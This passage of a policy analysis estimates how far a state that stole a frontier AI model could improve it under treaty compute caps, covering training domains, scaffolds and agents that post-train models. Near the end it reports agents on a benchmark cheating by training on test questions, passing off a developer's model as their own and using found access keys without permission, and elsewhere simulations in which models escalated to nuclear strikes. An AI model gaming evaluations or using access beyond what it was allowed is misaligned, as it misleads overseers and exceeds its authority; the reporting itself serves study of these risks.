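Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern route, and an enemy submarine can wait on only one of them. In past voyages, the submarine waited in the north 60% of the time. A model trained against this record learns to send every convoy south, and 60% of them get through. Once the enemy notices, it keeps the submarine in the south, and no more get through. Choosing the route by coin flip would let half the convoys through whatever the enemy did. A trainer who tested the model only against the old record would have rated this safer policy as worse.

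Self-play can solve this problem in strictly competitive games between two sides. The model plays against copies of itself, and each copy learns to exploit the other's predictable moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way in 2017. A crisis between states isn't strictly competitive, because both sides lose if it ends in a nuclear war. Each side's best move also depends on what the other believes and whether it keeps its promises. Copies of a model can settle on signals that work between them but that a foreign government would misread.

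Meta's CICERO, published in *Science* in 2022, is the best-known attempt to deal with this. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately, make alliances and often break them. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its language model had 2.7 billion weights, which was small even in 2022.

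CICERO's designers combined self-play with human data, because earlier programs trained by self-play alone had developed styles of play that worked badly with people. They trained its language model on messages from about 40,000 human games and kept its planning close to how people play. CICERO was a considerable achievement, but it depended on advantages that strategists lack. Diplomacy has fixed rules, every player can see the whole board, and each game has a definite result within hours. There is no archive of 40,000 comparable crises that records what each government said in private.

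### Forecasting as a partial substitute

Forecasting what will happen is a narrower task than deciding what a government should do, and its questions eventually have answers. Published results show that reinforcement learning can improve a model's forecasting with little compute. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on eight H100 chips, using 10,000 real prediction-market questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. If the model gave four 2,000-token answers to each question, the training took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the post-training cap.

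| Forecaster | Brier score on 1,265 questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Market prices | 0.151 |

The trained model beat o1 by a small but statistically significant margin. Some of its lead may come from combining several forecasts, because a single forecast from a version trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. Market prices were still much better than any of the models' forecasts. A government might therefore get better short-term forecasts from a market than from a model trained this way, although few markets cover the questions intelligence services care about most.

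GRPO, the usual training method, also had problems with forecasting. It divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so a disastrous error can have about the same effect on the weights as a trivial one. Under ordinary GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, including forecasts of exactly zero for events that were unlikely but possible. Without the division, the share fell to 8%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish. Turtel and colleagues had to add further safeguards to keep training stable on the larger set of questions. For a government, a model that gives an unlikely attack zero probability would be worse than one whose forecasts are often vague.

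More recent results don't clearly show how far this can go. The small model that Afifi and colleagues trained beat all four frontier models they tested, though it only narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5. But unless their paper uses a different scale, both models did slightly worse on average than someone who answered 50% to every question. The questions may have been hard, but in that case matching a frontier model on them would be weak evidence of strategic foresight.

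Training on live events avoids the risk that the model already knows the answers, but it takes much longer. In *FutureWorld*, models make predictions, and their weights are updated once the outcomes are known. Three open models improved over time this way. If every question took a week to resolve and the trainer waited for each batch, a year would allow only 52 updates. At that rate, the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take 200 years. A trainer can run many batches at once, but the scores then always apply to forecasts made by a week-old version of the model. If questions took a year to resolve, training would have long since changed the model that made the forecasts.

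### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models play governments in invented crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations of eight fictional countries with each of five models. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them.

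These studies are good reasons not to let present models make such decisions, but they provide much less evidence about whether training could produce a good strategist. A trainer could easily penalize every nuclear strike, and the model would stop ordering them in that simulation. Nobody could tell whether the model had learned to manage a crisis or only to avoid nuclear strikes, because there has been no nuclear war, and only a handful of close calls, to compare its decisions with.

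Comparing a model's choices with those of human experts is more practical. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Models and national security experts agreed on many actions but differed significantly on others. Agreement with experts can be a usable score, but it rewards a model for copying them, including any mistakes they share. A state could use it to train a model to the level of a competent staff officer, but not to find out whether the model had become better than its generals.

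### Biology and chemistry

In biology, an experiment can show, often quite clearly, whether a new drug molecule works as intended, but it takes days or weeks, trained staff and materials. Repeating an experiment can also give a different result, so one test per attempt may not be enough.

Experiments take too long to be the only way of scoring a large reinforcement learning run. If a state wanted to score 3.1 million attempts with tests that take a week each, a very large laboratory running 1,000 tests at once would need 3,100 weeks, or about 60 years. A data centre with 512 H100s could do the computing in under two weeks, so the cap would not be the limiting factor.

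Published projects that connect AI to a laboratory have used far fewer tests. In 2025, Nathan Frey and colleagues at the drug company Genentech used machine learning to propose antibodies, tested them, and used the results to improve the next proposals. After four rounds and just over 1,800 tested variants, the best ones bound to their targets 3 to 100 times as strongly as the originals. Automation makes more tests possible. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost by 40%. That is still only about 1% of 3.1 million tests. GPT-5 also received the results as text, which did not change its weights.

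However, a program trained on earlier measurements can estimate a molecule's properties in a fraction of a second and reject most proposals without an experiment. Suppose 1% of a model's proposals are good, and the program approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It then approves 5.85% of all proposals, or about 181,000 out of 3.1 million. Testing all of these would take three and a half years instead of 60, and testing a random tenth of them would take about four months.

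This reply is largely right, and ether0 shows how much predictors can achieve. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the non-profit FutureHouse trained ether0 from an open model with 24 billion weights, using 640,730 chemistry problems and no new experiments. Ordinary code could check answers to about two thirds of the problems, for example by testing whether a proposed molecule had the right formula. Trained predictors helped to score nearly 30%, including requests to make a molecule more soluble. For about 2.5%, no accurate predictor existed, so the model had to answer multiple-choice questions for which a measured answer was already on file.

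Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 did better than frontier models and human experts at designing molecules. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many categories. The final phase of training ran for four days on 384 H100s. At 30% of rated speed, that is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would need approval under the draft treaty but would fit under its post-training cap. Earlier phases, which trained seven specialised versions, would add to this total.

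This is some of the best evidence that a derivative can beat much stronger models in a field that their developers have neglected. But molecular design is unusual in combining short answers, instant scores and large public collections of measurements. The comparison also used frontier models from mid-2025, and developers may have trained on such tasks since then.

It also shows the main weakness of predictors. During training, ether0 began to propose molecules with undesirable features that the scoring did not penalise. The researchers had to filter these out and later add a bonus for better-quality molecules. A predictor is usually most reliable for molecules similar to those already measured, but reinforcement learning favours any molecule that scores highly, including strange ones the predictor gets wrong. In the example above, only about 15% of the approved proposals were good even before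 the model had learned to exploit errors. The trainer therefore has to keep running experiments to correct the predictor, so laboratory work still limits how far the training can safely go, though much less than in the 60-year calculation.

### Practical help in the laboratory

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little practical help to people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers switched off, while the others had only the internet.

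Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. People with the models did better in four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Combining all the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected about 19% of the people without models to finish, so the trial was too small to determine whether the models help.

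Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in physical skills, which people learn more easily by watching. Further training on written questions would probably do little to help with those skills. The models also often gave wrong answers when participants asked for specific materials. Better training could correct this, and may already have done so in newer models.

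The trial has limited relevance to a state that steals a frontier model, because a state can employ experienced biologists, who know how to ask good questions and recognise bad answers. They would depend less on the model for basic skills and might gain more from its suggestions. The trial does show that high scores on biology tests are weak evidence that a model is useful in practice, so a state that trained a stolen model on such tests could easily overestimate how useful it is.

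### Scores, delays and likely gains

The table's last column is a judgement about how much 10^23 FLOP of further training would add to a finished frontier model. It is most uncertain for military engineering, because outsiders know less about that field than about the others and a state's own records could make the most difference there.

| Domain | Source of the score | Delay | Likely gain under a cap |
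|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automatic check | Seconds to about a day | Small, because the stolen model already starts very high |
| Military engineering | Physics simulation, corrected by real tests | Minutes to hours; months for real tests | Possibly large on narrow tasks that developers neglected |
| Military planning | Simulated operations | Seconds to hours | Moderate for logistics, doubtful for combat |
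| Short-term forecasting | Real events | None for past questions, days to months for live ones | Modest; published models remain behind prediction markets |
| Strategy in a crisis | War-game rules or expert opinion | Years for real outcomes, if they ever become clear | Better imitation of experts, with no good way to verify more |
| Molecular design | Code and trained predictors | Seconds | Possibly large by the predictor's score, smaller in the laboratory |
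| Laboratory biology | Experiments | Days to weeks | Small, because laboratory capacity runs out long before compute |

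## Tools and scaffolding around unchanged weights

A state can also get more out of a stolen model by improving its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and memory. This uses no training FLOP, so it doesn't count toward either of the draft treaty's caps.

### One work loop

Suppose an engineer asks a model to find out why a program crashes. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model writes a short plan and calls the first tool, perhaps to run the program. The scaffold runs it and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then writes its findings to a notes file, edits the code and calls a tool to run the tests. If a test fails, the loop starts again with the new error message. It ends when the tests pass or the model reaches its token limit.

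A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to shorten what it passes to the model. It can drop the oldest text or have the model replace that text with a summary, a process engineers call compaction.

Some scaffolds do little more than run this loop. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes two scaffolds it uses for most of its measurements. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

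### Compute-equivalent gain

One scaffold may add ten points on a programming test and another may add five on a science test, which makes them hard to compare with each other or with more training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

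C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute developers would have needed to reach the improved score by training alone. If a stolen model trained with 10^26 FLOP does as well with a new scaffold as a 10^27 FLOP model would without it, the gain, C′/C, is 10. During a freeze, nobody could lawfully train the larger model.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for small models that used some technique to beat larger models without it. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the techniques had gains equivalent to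 more than a fivefold increase.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
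| Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | 1× |

Any extra training that a technique needs would count towards the cap. If it takes 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model, then for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP it would take 10^23 FLOP, exactly the post-training cap. The share should be smaller for a frontier model, because developers pre-train larger models on more text but don't need many more examples to teach them to use a calculator.

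These gains apply to particular tests. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic but not translation, whereas more pre-training would probably help with both. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual figures and did not know how much several techniques would add when combined.

The age of the estimates matters more for a thief. They come from models of 2023 and earlier, and developers have since trained frontier models to reason step by step and use tools. A stolen model of this kind already includes the gains from those techniques, so the thief can't get them again by adding scaffolding.

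### How much the choice of scaffold still matters

Recent evidence suggests that good scaffolds improve models' performance on software tasks less than they used to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best external scaffolds with a simple ReAct loop on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%. The difference has since shrunk, though AISI could not rule out that this was because models already solved most of the problems, leaving little room for improvement.

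*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports figures that show the same trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that small range comes from differences between the two models.

METR compared developers' own scaffolds with its simple ones by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. It recalculated the results many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Anthropic's Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. GPT-5 had a longer one with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token allowance for Claude Code barely changed its result. METR's versions of both products were somewhat rough, so better-adapted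 ones might have done moderately better.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several kinds of task. After adjusting for price and type of test, they found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But on one test, the same change of scaffold helped some models and made others worse.

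The studies probably disagree largely because they compared different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly measured specialised scaffolds against a single general-purpose one, and they acknowledge that a different baseline would have changed the results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three capable coding scaffolds with three open models on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A state may therefore gain a great deal by replacing a bad scaffold with a decent one, but it should expect much less from replacing one that is already decent, at least for programming.

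### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

The clearest recent example of a large effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the test's creators, ARC Prize, gives the model's scores with two harnesses (another word for scaffolds).

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
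|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and compacts the history when it gets long.

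OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

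More reasoning can't explain Astra's improvement. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. Even with reasoning set to none, it scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than it did with the Standard harness and reasoning set to maximum.

The 37-point gap between the two best scores is still a poor guide to what scaffolds add elsewhere. Losing access to its earlier reasoning severely handicaps a model in a game whose rules it must discover, but would matter much less on a short programming task. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The Standard harness removed that reasoning, so the gap partly measures the harm from using a scaffold that doesn't suit the model. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the work a government would want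 done.

The weights clearly mattered too. Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same kind of memory, although it played a different set of games, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### Thinking for longer

A thief can also let the model use more tokens on each task. Ord's comparison of Claude Sonnet before and after reasoning training shows how much this can add. To separate the effect of extra tokens from that of training, he plotted the scores of the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against the number of tokens it used. He then estimated from the plot how well it would have scored with only as many tokens as the older model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed its gain over the older model at that token count to training.

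| Test | Points from training | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* had split the gain for the same two models about evenly between training and extended thinking. It put the total compute-equivalent gain at roughly 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI credited training with everything the newer model gained with extended thinking off. In that mode, the newer model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of that gain came from longer output. Ord's method corrects for this, though both estimates depend on the assumption that the two models differ only in their reasoning training.

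A finished model can already make good use of extra tokens, so a thief needs compute only to run it. By Ord's exchange rate, using three times as many tokens is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and it takes no training compute. If the developer had used 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase would take another 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 900 times the post-training cap.

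Tests on newer models show large gains from bigger token allowances. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. When AISI raised the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, a 50-million-token attempt takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A state could make 5,000 such attempts with as much compute as the post-training cap allows.

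Raising a model's token allowance brings diminishing returns. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the allowance added about the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A model can't check a strategic assessment this way, so letting it think for longer may not improve the assessment much.

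### Training a model inside its scaffold

A third source of gain, which does change the weights, is reinforcement learning inside the scaffold that customers will use. This adapts the model to particular tools and ways of working. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 this way, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Skills learned this way may not carry over to other settings. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test of models that other researchers had fine-tuned for a scaffold called SWE-agent. On a task that involved writing part of a program, these models beat the original model when all used the scaffold. Only one of the fine-tuned models was tested without the scaffold, and it did no better than the original.

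A thief who takes only the weights could therefore lose some of the performance that customers see. Gundlach and colleagues make this point and add that the more closely a developer has fitted the model and scaffold together, the less the theft matters. They speculate that Anthropic may benefit from this, because Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their tests. METR's comparison is evidence against a large effect, since Opus 4.5 did just as well in a simple loop not adapted to it.

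### What a thief can build

Much of the tooling a thief would lack is already public or easy to copy. Codex's command-line software is open source, and the code of Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any customer can use the features behind Astra's higher ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI's customers never see the model's private reasoning, but a thief running the model on its own machines can read and store all of it.

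Outsiders can also build strong scaffolds for models they did not train. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with an open-source scaffold, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but TNW reports that Nvidia also built a scaffold that Opus 5 used to clear every level.

The stolen model could build some of its own tools and scaffolding. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote tools for each game, including a route finder for a maze and a program that predicted how the guards would move. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that started with only a command line and improved its own scaffold automatically. It reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, and the resulting scaffold worked with four families of models. Long-term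 memory added 5.6 points and better tools added 3.3, while the rewritten instructions lowered the score by 2.3. However, a deliberately minimal scaffold has reached about 74% on the same test, so the system's main achievement was improving its scaffold without human designers.

A state would gain most from scaffolds for its own work, which the developer had no reason to build. It could connect the model to its engineering simulators, or let the model search secret records instead of fine-tuning it on them. Searching avoids the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause. It also keeps the records out of the weights, so officials could still control who sees which files.

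But users of open models can build the same tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that the choice of scaffold matters more for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the score of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, and GPT-5's by up to 11%. Better scaffolds could therefore narrow the gap between a stolen model and the best open one.

Larger token allowances seem to have the opposite effect, because newer models make better use of them. AISI found that the recent trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. If that applies to its earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the doubling time falls to about 2.9 months. A stolen model four to seven months ahead of open models could then handle cyber tasks about 2.6 to 5.2 times as long as they can, instead of 1.8 to 2.8 times, provided the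 state has enough chips to run it at 50 million tokens per task.

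## Training tasks, experiments and staff, and what the stolen model can supply

Further training takes much longer to set up than a new scaffold, which a state can try in an afternoon and drop if it doesn't help. Somebody has to build thousands of training tasks, find a recipe that works and notice when a run is going wrong. A state that does this badly will waste its compute allowance. The stolen model can do some of this work.

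### Building the tasks

The post-training cap leaves room to train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 195,000 tasks, counting repeats. If the state uses each task 25 times, it needs about 7,800 different tasks.

Some runs have needed fewer tasks. According to Patel and AJ, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one reinforcement learning stage for a Qwen model. But the questions had to be new to the model, as hard as possible while still within its reach, and spread across many subjects. The surest way to find such questions is to let the model try many candidates. If a state gave its model 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens at each of 100,000 candidate questions, generating the answers would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of the post-training cap, without changing any weights. Alibaba's next stage covered more than 20 fields. Alibaba did not disclose how many questions it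 used there, but Patel and AJ believe it was many more than in the earlier stage.

Tasks can easily cost more than the compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of rated speed, 10^23 FLOP costs about $190,000. If each task took an expert one day, at $500 a day, 7,800 tasks would cost $3.9 million, about 20 times as much. Frontier developers plan on a larger scale. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments, which combine tasks with the software in which a model acts and receives its score.

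Much of the difficulty in building a training environment is ordinary engineering. Patel and AJ explain that an environment has to respond quickly, survive crashes, handle many attempts at once, and stop the model from overloading the machine or escaping from it. Tasks in which a model operates a computer can last for hours, and websites interrupt them with tests meant to block bots. A state that wanted to train on its own military software would have to build most of this itself, because no supplier sells an environment for a secret system.

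### Trial runs

Developers also use a great deal of compute before the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used spending figures that each published before selling shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
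|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

These shares are rough. The OpenAI figure comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how much research compute OpenAI had bought that year, because the documents spread the cost over several years. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from a single video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the family's research costs.

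If a state needed nine times as much compute for preparation as for its final run, preparing for a run at the post-training cap would require another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30% of rated speed, that preparation would take about six years on 16 H100s, but ten weeks on 512 chips in a monitored facility.

The figure is probably lower for a thief. Denain and Wu measured spending, and chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the ratio in FLOP is smaller. The three companies also had to pre-train their models, which a thief doesn't. For *Vector Policy Optimization*, preliminary and failed runs raised the total only about 2.4-fold. But Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers of reasoning models might need many parallel experiments to learn which problems and scoring methods work. It added that even fairly open developers had published nothing about these costs.

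Under the draft treaty, a state could run many trials below 10^22 FLOP without seeking permission, but small trials can mislead. For example, Khatri and colleagues had problems with GSPO that became serious only on the larger model, Scout.

A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked for others. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their data. MiniMax fits it, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to imitate the model. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question. The argument applies to a thief only until it matches the model it stole, because to surpass that model it has to try things that may not have worked for anyone.

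### People who have done it before

Patel and AJ think reinforcement learning requires much larger engineering teams than pre-training. Much of what these engineers know is hard to find in papers because it consists of recognising trouble early. One of Patel and AJ's examples is AlphaChip, a Google system that arranges components on a computer chip. Its score combined only three measured quantities, but the engineers needed extensive experiments to decide how to weight them.

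Mistakes by AI agents show what an inexperienced team can get wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues had agents train small models and examined 100 of the sessions. In 23, the agent mishandled the token that marks the end of a text, so the trained model could not end its answers properly. In 22, the agent used too little training data. Some agents tried one recipe after another without reading the model's wrong answers.

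After the researchers added written instructions about these faults, the first fell to 14 of 100 sessions and the second to 3. So some of this experience can be written down and stolen. China already has many engineers who have trained strong models. A state without an AI industry would have to hire such engineers, which might become easier if a freeze put people at the large developers out of work.

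### Tasks and solutions from the model itself

A stolen model can write training tasks, most reliably when it starts from material people have already made. Gao and colleagues built an automatic pipeline that searches for usable datasets in papers from leading AI conferences and in an existing collection of tests. Agents find the data, install the scoring software and check that it runs. The pipeline began with 547 candidates, got 315 environments running and kept 281. About a third of these test general knowledge.

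One of their filters kept a task only if GPT-5-mini scored at least ten percentage points higher on it than a small Qwen model, which showed that the small model had something to learn. A state can't use this filter if the stolen model it is training is the strongest it has, because it has no better model for the comparison. It would have to rely on tasks that the model solves some of the time, and trust that the recorded answers are correct.

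The model can also produce worked solutions. Gao and colleagues recorded stronger models as they carried out post-training, kept the 324 best sessions, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters on them. Its score on PostTrainBench, a test of post-training, rose from 13.1 to 29.9. GLM-5.2, an open model that Gao and colleagues describe as stronger than the ones they recorded, scored 29.5. Even if the 1,240 pieces of these sessions used for training averaged 100,000 tokens, the fine-tuning would have taken only about 9 × 10^18 FLOP.

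The choice of training sessions mattered a great deal. On a shorter version of the test, a model trained on sessions without obvious bad habits scored 31, and one trained on sessions that ended in an improvement scored 26. A model trained only on sessions that met both conditions scored 53. A thief could filter the stolen model's own work in the same way.

But selection works only if there are successes to select. The agents rarely improved a model on hard mathematics, so the filters removed nearly all of those sessions, and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored zero on the AIME part of the short test. A thief at the frontier would have the same shortage of successes on the tasks it most wants to improve. The stolen model can also judge answers, but on open-ended work it is likely to overlook the same errors as the copy that made them.

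### Agents that post-train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model can run the experiments itself. An agent gets a small base model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, but no starting code or data. The benchmark pairs each of four base models with each of seven tests, making 28 combinations. At 30% of the H100's rated speed, ten hours comes to about 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that needs approval under the draft treaty.

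In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model with 4 billion weights to write short programs. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove copies of the test problems and started training on 203,000 examples. This was far too many, and the run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, repaired a missing file and trained a model that scored 28.7%. It used its remaining time for another run, which scored 37.3%. The session's Claude usage cost $4.62.

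Agents have improved quickly at this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9% across the tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% in early 2026. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system, which runs on GLM-5.2. The table compares the last two results with those of the base models and of the versions post-trained by the models' own developers.

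| Test | Base models | GPT-5.6 Sol's models | TrainExplorer's models | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs | 12.8 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
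| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Part of the improvement comes only from answering in the required format. The base models scored 8.5% on science questions where random guessing would give 25%, because they often didn't answer in that format. Rank and colleagues found that showing the base models a few examples, without training them, raised their average from 7.5% to 18.1%. Measured from 18.1%, Opus 4.6 achieved about 15% of the gain that the developers' own versions show, and TrainExplorer achieved about 63%. The benchmark's rules changed somewhat between the two results, but the increase is still large for well under a year.

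The agents did best on narrow tasks that could be scored exactly. They beat the developers at function calling, which is easier if the model doesn't have to keep its other abilities. They remained far behind in writing and competition mathematics.

Agents also waste many experiments. In the runs that Gao and colleagues analysed, only 21% of GPT-5.5's training attempts improved on its best result so far, compared with 41% for GLM-5.2 and 49% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Agents also tend to stay with their first idea. Claude Code changed its training strategy in 9.5% of cases, compared with 37.5% for *TrainExplorer*, which chooses strategies from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one component at a time. On one of the base models, removing the library lowered *TrainExplorer*'s average from 37.8% to 32.5%, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.2%. Published research can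 therefore make up for some of what the agents lack.

Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting a developer's finished model as their own work, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A state that left a stolen model to run its experiments would have to watch for this, or it might use its compute allowance to train a copy that had only memorised the test.

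These results are weaker evidence about a stolen frontier model than they may seem. The agents worked on models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, for which the internet holds plenty of suitable data. They could also have a stronger model write answers for the small one to imitate, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in 10 of its 28 runs. They were trying to match a result that expert teams had already achieved, whereas a thief has to improve a model beyond the point where its developer stopped. Gao and colleagues state that they have not used the models they trained to build improved successors.

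The theft may not add much here. GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek model are both open, and with good scaffolds they score about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a state could use either to post-train its models without stealing anything.

### Open-ended research

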